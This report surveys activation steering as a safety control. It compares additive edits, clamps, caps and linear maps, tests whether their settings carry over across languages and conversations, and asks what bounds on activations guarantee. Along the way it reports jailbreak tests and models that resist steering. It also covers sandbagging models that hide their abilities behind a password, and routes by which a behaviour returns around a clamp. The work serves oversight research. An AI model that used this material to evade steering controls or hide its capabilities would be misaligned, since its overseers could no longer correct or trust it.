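The operations would be addition, a fixed clamp, a cap and a linear map, all along one direction, at one layer and on the same tokens. Each would run under four conditions:

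- always on, which for the cap means removing its threshold and so turning it into a clamp
- behind one shared, learned gate
- behind a perfect gate that uses the true label of each prompt
- behind a gate that opens at random, as often as the learned one does

If the operations differ when always on but perform alike behind the shared gate, the gate explains the difference. If they still differ behind the perfect gate, the operation itself matters. If they differ with the learned gate but not the perfect one, that would mean the gate's errors affect some operations more than others. The random gate tests whether an edit does less harm because it acts at the right moments or only because it acts less often.

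The gate should decide once per prompt, based on unedited activations. A gate that decides at every token would soon decide differently for each operation, because the edited models write different text. This would again mix the effect of the gate's decisions with the effect of the operation.

The experimenters would also need to test the same number of strengths for each of the 16 combinations on a set of tuning prompts. For each combination, they would keep the strength that reduced the unwanted behaviour to an agreed level, such as 5 percent cheating, and measure the damage on new prompts.

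The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. To reliably detect a drop in solved tasks from 75 to 70 percent, each combination would need about 1,250 runs, or 20,000 in all. With agents that take three hours per run, that is about 60,000 hours of computing. Giving every combination the same tasks and comparing results task by task would reduce the number of runs, and short questions would take far less computing than long coding sessions.

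Those questions should include harmless ones that resemble the unwanted behaviour, such as a teacher asking how students might trick an automatic grader. The gate will make most of its mistakes on these questions, and the operations should differ most in the damage they do when the gate is wrong.

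## Whether a setting chosen in one context holds in another

An operator chooses every setting of an edit on calibration data. Users then bring text in other languages, on other subjects and of other lengths, and some try to defeat the edit. The direction, the strength, the threshold and the population to which the operator fitted a map can each fail to carry over. Small examples from earlier in this report include LiSeCo's trouble switching Gemma to Spanish in computer code, the shift in toxicity when Makarov compressed two models, and the new thresholds that Meek and colleagues set for writing tasks.

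Each operation can fail in different ways. In the invented example used so far, projections for ordinary text have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those for harmful text have mean 6 and standard deviation 2. Suppose a new context either raises every projection by 3 or doubles it, while the operator keeps the old settings.

| Edit | Settings that must carry over | Every projection rises by 3 | Every projection doubles |
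|---|---|---|---|
| Add −6 | direction, strength | harmful average lands on the ordinary one | harmful average stops halfway, at 6 |
| Clamp to 0 | direction, target value | all text ends up 3 below the ordinary average | all text ends up at the ordinary average |
| Cap at 2 | direction, threshold | lowers 84% of ordinary tokens | lowers 16% of ordinary tokens |
| Linear map 0.5(p − 6) | direction, means and spreads of both populations | harmful average lands 1.5 below the ordinary one | harmful average lands 3 above the ordinary one |

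Addition still works after the shift because it depends only on the distance between harmful and ordinary text, which hasn't changed. It fails when that distance doubles. The cap depends on where ordinary text lies, so it fails after the shift but still works when the distance doubles. For a gated edit, the detector must also work in the new context.

### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

The best evidence on thresholds comes from Yoo and colleagues, who rebuilt Qwen3-32B's Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Noise explains little of the difference between languages, because two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886.

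Similarity was higher for languages with a larger share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public collection of web text. It averaged 0.846 in high-resource languages, 0.777 in medium-resource ones and 0.577 in low-resource ones.

The model's default state (its average ordinary reply) lay above the published floor only in English, so a floor calibrated in English would alter normal behaviour in all 30 other languages. The gap was widest in low-resource languages: the default state's projection onto the English axis had a rank correlation of 0.831 with a language's share of web pages. A Swahili speaker asking for a recipe would get a larger correction than a German speaker making the same request, although neither conversation needs correcting.

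The direction and the threshold can fail independently, as in Chinese. The Chinese axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language. But the default state in Chinese was closer to the English Assistant end than in any other non-English language, so raising it to the English threshold would change it least.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that each language may need its own floor, but separate floors may work less well in low-resource languages, where they are needed most. They found that when the model gave clearly harmful replies to a jailbreak, it had moved from its default state by 8.0 percent of a typical activation's length in high-resource languages and 5.7 percent in low-resource ones. A floor in a low-resource language would then have less room between normal replies and harmful ones. This comparison covers only eight languages, and the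 confidence intervals overlap slightly.

Yoo and colleagues measured where the English floor would act, but they did not apply it and read the replies. Their measurements therefore don't show whether raising Swahili activations to the English level would make the answers safer, blander or less fluent.

### Steering in nine languages

They tested additive steering on replies in nine languages. Each prompt combined one of 315 harmful requests with AIM, a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1 percent of the requests. The strongest steering towards the Assistant lowered this rate to 22.9 percent, and steering away from it raised the rate to 57.7 percent.

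The choice of axis made little difference. When the team pushed away from the Assistant, each language's own axis produced 2.1 points more harmful help than the English axis. When they pushed towards the Assistant, as one would for safety, the own-language axis did better at every strength, but the difference was statistically clear at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points.

The gap is much smaller than the cosines suggest. A push along the English axis moves a Swahili activation only 38 percent as far along the Swahili axis as an equal push along the Swahili axis itself. The average over nine languages may hide a larger loss in Swahili, but overall the English direction seems to transfer better than the English threshold.

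Cosine similarity has also been a poor guide to whether other steering vectors work in new contexts. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) concerns vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue planted in the prompt. On Gemma-3 12B, one vector worked on other datasets even though it pointed in a different direction from their vectors. On Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately similar, yet steering was consistently effective on only one dataset. An operator therefore has to test a vector in each new context rather than rely on its similarity to other vectors.

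The language experiment doesn't test whether a strength chosen in one language also works in another, because the team rescaled the strength to the typical length of activations in each language. That length ranged from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese, so a vector of fixed length would be about 1.5 times as large relative to the activations in Greek as in Chinese.

### What a misplaced threshold costs

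Thresholds can also misfire within one language. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a linear classifier on honest and dishonest replies to 50 scenarios and used its boundary, m, as a threshold. They compared ordinary addition with two edits that act only on tokens below m. One moves such a token to a fixed target s inside the honest range. The other reflects it across the boundary:

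p′ = p + 2α(m − p)

With α = 1, a token that scores 4 below the boundary ends up 4 above it, so the token that scored as most dishonest now scores as most honest.

On Llama 3.3 70B, activations from ordinary benchmark prompts fell below or around the honesty threshold. The fixed-target edit then damaged the model's general abilities, while the reflection largely preserved them, probably because the fixed target moves ordinary tokens further. If the threshold m is 0, the target is 5 and an ordinary token sits at −0.5, the fixed target moves the token by 5.5, the reflection by 1 and a floor at m by 0.5. Floors and reflections therefore do little damage when ordinary text falls just below the threshold, but they protect the model less well if activations for a whole language fall far below it.

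### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

The effect of additive steering can change sign from one input to the next, even though the method has no threshold to set wrongly. In the classic study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, on 40 sets of two-option questions. For each question they tried seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line relating the multiplier to the model's preference for the intended answer. A negative slope means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

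In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation between inputs came from details unrelated to the behaviour, such as whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though these labels were balanced in the calibration data.

Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour. Vectors that worked on plain prompts usually still worked, though on average less well. The rank correlation between the two kinds of prompt was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. Poorer transfer when behaviour differs is a drawback for a safety control, which matters most on prompts that have changed the model's behaviour.

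Some of this unreliability is predictable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within each pair of examples pointed in similar directions, and when activations from the two kinds of example separated cleanly along the resulting vector. An operator can check both conditions before deployment. Rewording the calibration prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which fits the result for the English axis.

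Calibration data with a narrow range of topics can also make a vector less effective. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts from data in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one group of topics. A plain vector, the concept's average minus the average of all the classes, had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of that topic. Its steering quality score fell from 0.565 with balanced data to 0.306.

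Their remedy, CCS, uses the other concepts to find out what is incidental. For each class c, a matrix S_c records how widely its activations scatter around a common centre. The method computes

A = S_target − r · (average S_c of the other classes)

where r sets how heavily to penalise scatter that other classes share. It keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along the leading eigenvectors of A, the directions in which the target scatters most compared with the rest. With the same skewed data, this vector had a similarity of only 0.071 to the topic and scored 0.543.

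### Sharp directions

A more ambitious explanation of backfiring looks at how the rest of the model responds to the vector. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, define a loss L(v), which is low when a steered model is likely to begin its reply with a word that signals the wanted behaviour. They then compute H, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the steering vector. If the vector changes by a small amount d, the loss changes by approximately

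g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient. Along the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, even a small d has a large effect. These are the sharp directions. The team argues that they reflect how strongly later layers amplify a change, which varies from input to input and has little to do with the behaviour itself.

The sharp part of an ordinary steering vector is small, typically 1 to 5 percent of its squared length, but a small part can dominate. Suppose it makes up 2.6 percent and curvature there is 100 times as great as elsewhere. It then contributes 73 percent of the second-order term. The proposed correction subtracts the vector's components along the 15 sharpest directions, e₁ to e₁₅:

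v_clean = v − (e₁·v)e₁ − … − (e₁₅·v)e₁₅

Finding these directions takes 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer, and the cleaned vector costs nothing extra to use.

Azizi and colleagues tested the explanation on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with four behaviours and three layers each. Steering along only the sharp part of the vector gave the wrong result on 53 to 100 percent of inputs across the 36 combinations. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an input counts as wrong whenever the steered model assigns a higher probability to the unwanted first word than to the wanted one, even if the unsteered model did too. Vectors built from random directions also gave the wrong result on 60 to 86 percent of inputs in most combinations.

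Judging whole replies by their first words was also misleading. By that measure, the sharp part suppressed refusal on every input in Llama. But when the team steered along it, both Qwen and Llama refused 95 to 97 percent of harmless questions. This fits the team's later description of the sharp directions as noise better than the claim that they reverse behaviour.

In written replies, the cleaned vector outperformed the plain one in all 25 comparisons. Unsteered Qwen refused 78 percent of harmful requests. A plain vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this to 36–44 percent, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98 percent. In Llama, the plain vector lowered refusal from 62 percent to 24–52 percent, while the cleaned vector raised it to 74–76 percent. For sycophancy, cleaning mostly reduced the harm that steering did to honesty.

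The size of the gain is uncertain because the plain vector's results vary so much. At layer 10 of Qwen, it produced 44 percent refusal in one comparison and 92 percent in another, and Azizi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Cleaning added 54 points over the first figure but 8 over the second. Cleaning also made the vector more effective at suppressing refusal when reversed. Qwen complied at least partly with 80 percent of harmful requests under the reversed cleaned vector, compared with 68 percent under the reversed plain one.

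All of these tests used new prompts of the same kind as the calibration prompts. The sharp directions are estimated from a dozen examples at one strength, so they are another setting that might not hold in another language or on another subject.

### Long conversations

Most operators tune an edit on single replies, but in a conversation the steered replies become part of the model's input for later turns. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings on the first reply, then ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B using five concepts. The table shows the share of replies that expressed the concept and were fluent.

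| Method | First reply | Twentieth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the CCS vector | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear maps (AcT) | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 36% | 10% |

Contrastive Activation Addition ended in loops of repeated text. CCS is also plain addition at one layer, so addition alone doesn't cause the repetition, and the choice of vector matters a lot. The linear maps were weaker than the system prompt at first, but both lost a broadly similar share of their initial success.

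Steering can also wear off during a conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracks the values models express from turn to turn. In one condition, Contrastive Activation Addition moved Llama 3.1 8B from universalism towards power for three or four turns, and then the effect drifted back towards zero. Steering would still appear to have worked if the effect were averaged over the whole conversation.

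*DIAL* (2026) presents a trained method that steers every token, and its effect also weakened over a conversation. From the second turn to the tenth, its overall score was 0.65 lower than for the same requests asked on their own. Adding earlier conversation turns to half of the training requests largely fixed this. The score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over ten turns, whereas the original version's score fell to 0.75 by the tenth. Calibrating on long conversations is therefore a promising precaution, at least for trained vectors.

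Edits with a threshold may carry over to multi-turn conversations better than plain addition. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama a system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, and had a second copy of the model play the user for 5 or 10 turns. Addition and both threshold edits restored the wanted behaviour throughout. But addition caused the most repetition and the reflection caused the least, and in the 10-turn conversations addition also made the text less coherent. A likely reason is that a threshold edit leaves a token unchanged once the conversation shows the wanted behaviour, while addition keeps altering the activations.

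### Agents, reasoning models and altered weights

The honesty direction from those 50 scenarios also worked in quite different settings. On MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie, the two threshold edits raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 percent to 81.2 percent with the fixed target and 75.5 percent with the reflection. Herbster and colleagues then had agents play Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive the other players. Steering only the two impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49 percent to 95 percent with the fixed target and 80 percent with the reflection. The win rate is an imperfect measure of honesty, because impostors who play badly for any other reason also lose.

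The direction even worked after a change to the model's weights. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on risky financial advice had lowered its MASK score to 46.2 percent. Directions and thresholds taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4 and 74.6 percent. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained in one model also kept part of their effect in closely related models. An operator who updates a model may therefore be able to keep the old direction, but still needs to check the threshold.

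Evidence on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, is mostly about how they reason. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding vectors to two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models made them backtrack or express uncertainty more often on 50 unseen tasks, and that subtracting them had the opposite effect. This control over reasoning style is encouraging, but making a model hesitate more does not necessarily make it safer.

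### Production use

A company can steer a model during testing, or read its activations with probes, and still serve a model whose activations nobody edits. This makes public evidence about steering in served models easy to overread. Golden Gate Claude did run with an edited feature, but as a demonstration. An auditor may steer a model before release to bring out hidden behaviour. Herbster and colleagues steered models that other researchers had trained to conceal a quirk, and an investigating agent found the quirk about 80 to 90 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent using an earlier honesty-steering tool. Probes such as those built for Google's Gemini read activations without changing them.

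Anthropic presents activation capping as research and calls it an early step towards controlling a model's character. The work came out of two fellowship programmes and used open-weight models. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether any Claude model runs with activation capping, so the announcement isn't evidence for or against production use.

The experiments on languages, conversations and agents also used open-weight models, with fixed prompts or simulated users. They can show that a setting fails to carry over, but not how often it would fail with real customers. An operator who ran a floor in production could find out with little extra work by counting, for each language and type of task, at how many tokens the floor raises the activation and by how much.

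## What a bound on activations guarantees about behaviour

A cap at 2 keeps a projection at or below 2 whatever the user types, and the operator can know this without running any tests. But the operator cares about what the model writes or does. A guarantee about that has to hold at four levels: the edited value, the activations in later layers, the trait that the direction is meant to measure, and the final text or action.

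| Level | Clamp, cap or floor | Addition or linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Edited value | Meets its bound for every input | Bounded only if the original value was |
| Later layers | Meets its bound wherever the operator repeats the edit | Bounded only if the original value and the layers' contributions are |
| Trait | Limited if the direction captures all of it, even in edited activations | Reduced on average, if the direction captures it |
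| Text or action | Limited if the trait at the edited layers settles the outcome | Reduced on average, under the same condition |

### The edited value

In the invented example, harmful projections have mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The operator wants no projection above 2, a limit that about 98 percent of ordinary text already meets. In the last column, an attack raises every harmful projection by 4 before the edit.

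| Edit | Harmful text afterwards | Share above 2 | Share above 2 under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mean 6, standard deviation 2 | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| Add −6 | mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Gaussian map 0.5(p − 6) | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Cap at 2 | 2 or lower | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp to 0 | exactly 0 | 0 | 0 |

Addition does not by itself bound the projection. The result p + s is at most t exactly when p was at most t − s, so adding −6 brings a token down to 2 or lower only if it started at 8 or lower. Since 8 is one standard deviation above the harmful average, 15.9 percent of harmful tokens start too high. The Gaussian map works for tokens up to 10, two standard deviations above the average, and misses 2.3 percent, as would adding −8. A stronger push raises the cut-off, but an attack that raises projections further can still exceed it.

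Projections have a maximum in principle, because each layer rescales its input before using it and so can add only a limited amount, and the number of layers is fixed. An operator could calculate that maximum and subtract enough to offset it. But the maximum assumes the worst combination of contributions from every layer, so the subtraction would probably be far too strong for ordinary text.

Clamps can lose their guarantee too. A clamp behind a learned gate does nothing to the tokens that the gate misses. A cap avoids this because the value it limits also determines when it acts. Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature doesn't fix the value of the projection that later layers read.

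### Later layers

Suppose a cap sets the projection onto v to 2 at layer 20, and layer 21 then adds a contribution whose projection onto v is 5. The projection is now 7, even though the cap worked as designed. Layer 21 can rebuild the value from components of the activation orthogonal to v, or from other tokens. If the operator edits only the reply tokens, attention can still copy the trait from the unedited prompt tokens.

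Repeating a clamp at later layers extends its bound to them. Limits at several layers, like those on the Assistant Axis, hold at each of those layers but not after the last one. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction throughout the model, so the input to every later component had a value of 0 along it. An operator could apply a cap in the same way. Repeating an addition doesn't produce a bound at any layer, because each addition starts from a value that may already be too high.

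A model can also undo the effect of an edit to its activations through the text it writes. *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, when steered off topic, sometimes corrects itself and tries the answer again. The rate of these retries rose from 7.4 percent to 31.7 percent when the prompt instructed the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Setting 26 sparse autoencoder features to zero lowered the rate by a quarter, while zeroing random features did not lower it.

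AE Studio's *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, a summary of the same work, raises the possibility that models will also resist helpful steering, such as steering meant to suppress harmful output. If so, activations at the edited layer could stay within the bound while the model, as it continues generating text, returns to the behaviour the operator wanted to prevent.

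### Other directions for the same trait

Even a projection held at every layer limits the trait only if the direction captures all of it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't reveal which direction that is. The model gives every possible next token a score. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these scores with respect to the activation. Adding αv to the activation then changes the scores by approximately αJv. If J maps some vector v₀ to zero, then

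J(v + v₀) = Jv

so adding v + v₀ has the same effect as adding v. Any multiple of v₀ works too, which gives infinitely many vectors that no test of the output can tell apart.

The proof assumes that the later layers are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering has some effect. The result holds only to first order, so strong edits may behave differently. The proof also requires a nonzero vector v₀ that J maps to zero for every prompt. Such a vector may not exist, because J has about 50,000 rows and only a few thousand columns, and it changes from prompt to prompt.

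Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that such vectors are plentiful because activations in Llama 3.1 8B varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, and if they took one activation from each, the activations could have varied along at most 199 dimensions in any model. They also acknowledge that they did not verify that the unused dimensions are the ones J maps to zero.

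Their experiments steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B along five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait's classifier score by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also computed two sentiment vectors for Llama, one from a difference of averages and one from the direction in which the activations varied most. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that very different vectors can have similar effects.

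The scores for the next token were much less alike. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a vector of equal length at right angles to the steering vector, the scores moved 54 to 84 percent as far as steering had moved them in Llama, and 85 to 105 percent as far in Qwen. They point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further still, but nearly all of that difference in Qwen is explained by the fact that two unrelated vectors of equal length lie about 1.4 times that length apart. The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that quite different vectors can have similar effects on one measured trait.

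A component of a vector that has no effect on the trait is harmless when the vector is added, but it matters for a clamp or a limit because these edits also depend on the activation's projection onto the vector. Suppose that only an activation's first coordinate affects the trait. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect on the trait as adding (1, 1). But a token at (5, −5), which has a high level of the trait, has a projection of 0 on (1, 1), so a cap along that direction would leave it unchanged. An operator who has tested a vector by adding it therefore has to test it again as a cap.

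The proof concerns vectors that differ only in a part with no effect, so it doesn't show that a trait can take a separate route through the model. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) provide better evidence of that in *Activation Flow*. They made each of three models hide its abilities in two ways, by prompting it to underperform and by fine-tuning it so that good answers depended on a password. A fixed clamp is a known way to recover the abilities. The evaluator finds the difference between the average activations from honest and underperforming runs, then sets the projection along that difference to its average in the honest runs.

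The team built a similar clamp without any honest runs. They computed a vector that pushes the scores on 40 questions towards the correct answers, and used it to set the direction and the target value. Average accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 5 to 85 percent, compared with 92 percent for the honest models. The new direction was nearly orthogonal to the one from honest runs, with a median cosine of 0.05 in magnitude. Clamping along it also unlocked two of the fine-tuned models on which the honest direction failed.

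Clamping activations along one direction leaves their projection on a perpendicular direction unchanged, so a behaviour that either direction can produce may return through the second. However, the behaviour here was answering multiple-choice questions, and the team had full access to the model when they searched for the direction. An attacker who can only write prompts might not be able to use the second direction in this way.

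### Activations that no prompt produces

A probe can also be wrong about the activations that an edit creates. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their probes on unedited activations. After the edit, an activation from toxic text has an acceptable score along the probe's direction but is otherwise unchanged. The training data may contain few activations like this, so the probe's accuracy on them is uncertain.

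BarrierSteer's theorem covers both simple linear barriers and neural networks, but the rate of harmful answers still depended on which detector was used. In Tran and colleagues' test with 14 categories of harm, 2.9 percent of answers were harmful with linear barriers, compared with 0.9 percent with neural ones.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that additive steering produces activations that no prompt could. A model accepts only finitely many prompts up to its maximum length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a space of thousands of dimensions. Adding a vector moves an activation off its point, and the probability that it lands on another is zero, both for a random vector and for an ordinary difference of averages. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely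 differ again at the next.

These theorems apply to a fixed vector added at every token. They assume that the model uses very smooth activation functions, such as GELU but not ReLU, that its training started from random weights, and that the prompts used to compute the vector vary in length and wording. They also concern exact equality, so an activation that differs from a natural one only in the ninth decimal place counts as unreachable, even though the model would produce almost the same output from both. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close steered activations come to natural ones, and their proofs don't cover quantized models.

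Their experiments give some idea of the distance. They steered three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using one vector to suppress refusal and another to produce an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. A search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find a prompt whose activations matched. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, and even the closest candidates' activations were far from the steered ones. Those candidates usually spelled out the original prompt, so steering had moved the activations away from that prompt's without bringing them near any other's.

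The search covered only prompts of the original length, so the team also tried longer ones that began with up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Similar behaviour can therefore come from different activations, so testing prompts on the unedited model cannot replace testing the edited one.

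The result carries over only partly to clamps and limits. A cap or floor that isn't triggered leaves the activations as the prompt produced them. Once it is triggered, the proofs don't apply, because the amount added depends on the token and the rule has a kink at the threshold. A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. Finitely many prompts can produce only finitely many projections. If a clamp or cap sets the projection to 2 and 2 isn't one of those values, no prompt can produce the resulting activation. Even if 2 is one of them, the rest of the activation would also have to match.

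Limiting activations should keep them closer to their natural values than adding to them does, because a limit leaves the activations on most ordinary tokens unchanged. Mishra and colleagues tested only addition, so running the same search on capped activations would show whether they do stay closer.

### From the trait to the text

Even if the direction captured the trait perfectly, the text could still break the bound. LiSeCo's condition for a bound on activations to also hold for the text is rarely met. Cheng and Amo Alonso add that setting the minimum and maximum to the same score won't make the text score exactly that value, because of classifier uncertainty and numerical errors.

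Harm can also occur without the trait. An agent might delete the wrong database because it misread a file path, or forward a private document because it followed instructions on a web page. Neither mistake has to involve an unusual projection along a direction for malice or deception, so no edit along that direction would limit it.

### Bounding the failure rate by testing

Instead of trying to prove something at every level, an operator can measure the outcome directly. The operator fixes the model, the edit and all settings, runs the system on n independent conversations typical of its real use, and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. The operator can reject any q that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. After a clean test, the upper bound with 95 percent confidence is therefore

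1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in 300 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. A single failure would raise the bound to 1.6 percent. The calculation doesn't use activations, so it applies to addition, clamps and transport maps, and also to a system prompt with no activation edit.

A failure rate of 1 percent still allows 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. That may be possible for short replies that a classifier can score, but it is hardly practical for agents that run for hours.

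The bound also depends on how the operator runs the test. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 2 percent. Related trials also provide less information than independent ones. For example, BarrierSteer stopped every fixed attack on Gemma, with nine kinds of attack tried on each of 80 requests. The bound would be 0.4 percent if these were 720 independent trials, but if success depends mainly on the request, they count as closer to 80 trials and the bound is about 3.7 percent.

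Choosing among settings can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an operator tries 22 settings that each fail 1 percent of the time. Each has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is about 67 percent. The operator should test the chosen setting again on new conversations. Otherwise, a 1 percent bound that allows for all 22 attempts requires about 600 trials without a failure instead of 300.

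Even a well-run test bounds only the average failure rate across the conversations it covers. A 1 percent failure rate could mean a small risk everywhere or certain failure on a topic that makes up 1 percent of conversations, and an adversary who finds that topic can ask about it every time. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual prompt is impossible with finite data without strong assumptions. Even if the risk is equal everywhere, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also stops applying when the inputs change, for example when users write in another language or the agent gets a new tool.

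Unlike the statistical bound, a cap's bound holds for any input, including an adversarial one, but it covers only one number. The cap can also help an operator judge whether the statistical bound still applies. If the cap acts much more or less often in production than it did in the test, the inputs have probably changed.

### Conformal bounds and steering

Conformal methods use calibration data to choose a threshold that keeps the expected rate of some error below a chosen level. They assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but it also fails when the inputs change or an adversary chooses them.

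*CORA* (2026) applies one such method, conformal risk control, to agents that operate a phone. Each action that the agent proposes gets a risk score, and the agent carries it out on its own only if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. With n calibration actions and a permitted rate α, the method chooses the largest τ for which

(harmful actions below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration actions and an α of 1 percent, up to 9 harmful actions may fall below the threshold. The expected share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out is then at most 1 percent. If the agent carries out only half of the actions it proposes, up to 2 percent of those it carries out could be harmful.

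An operator may not be able to choose a steering strength in the same way. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, the standard method relies on the loss moving in only one direction as the setting changes. Lowering τ can only block more actions, but stronger steering can turn a good reply into a bad one. With BarrierSteer on Qwen, the adaptive attack succeeded 1.3 percent of the time at a strength of 0.3, 9.3 percent at 0.5 and 2.7 percent at 1, although the results varied a lot between runs. An operator could instead test a short list of strengths and account for the number tested, or fix the strength and calibrate a filter that decides which replies to release.

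Researchers have used related guarantees with steering, but to limit other kinds of error. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) intervenes in the choice of tokens rather than in activations, and uses a conformal bound to limit how often it intervenes in text that is already safe. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) steers robots with language. In cases where steering would make the robot perform worse, its threshold allows steering with probability at most α.

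The closest guarantee for activations comes from Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*. Their method, MERA, calibrates when and how strongly to steer, and doesn't steer when it can't make a confident correction. They describe it as provably either improving performance or leaving the model unchanged. This addresses the risk that steering makes a model worse, but when MERA doesn't steer, the model is no safer than before. None of these guarantees bounds the rate of harmful text from a model with edited activations.

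An operator who calibrated such a bound would need to do so with the edit switched on. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tests models under settings that differ from those used in calibration. In one test, with the models stored in 4 bits, the method had to produce sets of answers that included the right one 70 percent of the time. When the settings matched, all three Qwen2.5 models came within about a percentage point of that target. With the worst mismatch, the rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to about 60 percent, while the two larger models stayed within a point of the target or above it. The test didn't involve steering, but changing an edit's strength also changes the model, so an operator would have to recalibrate after each change.
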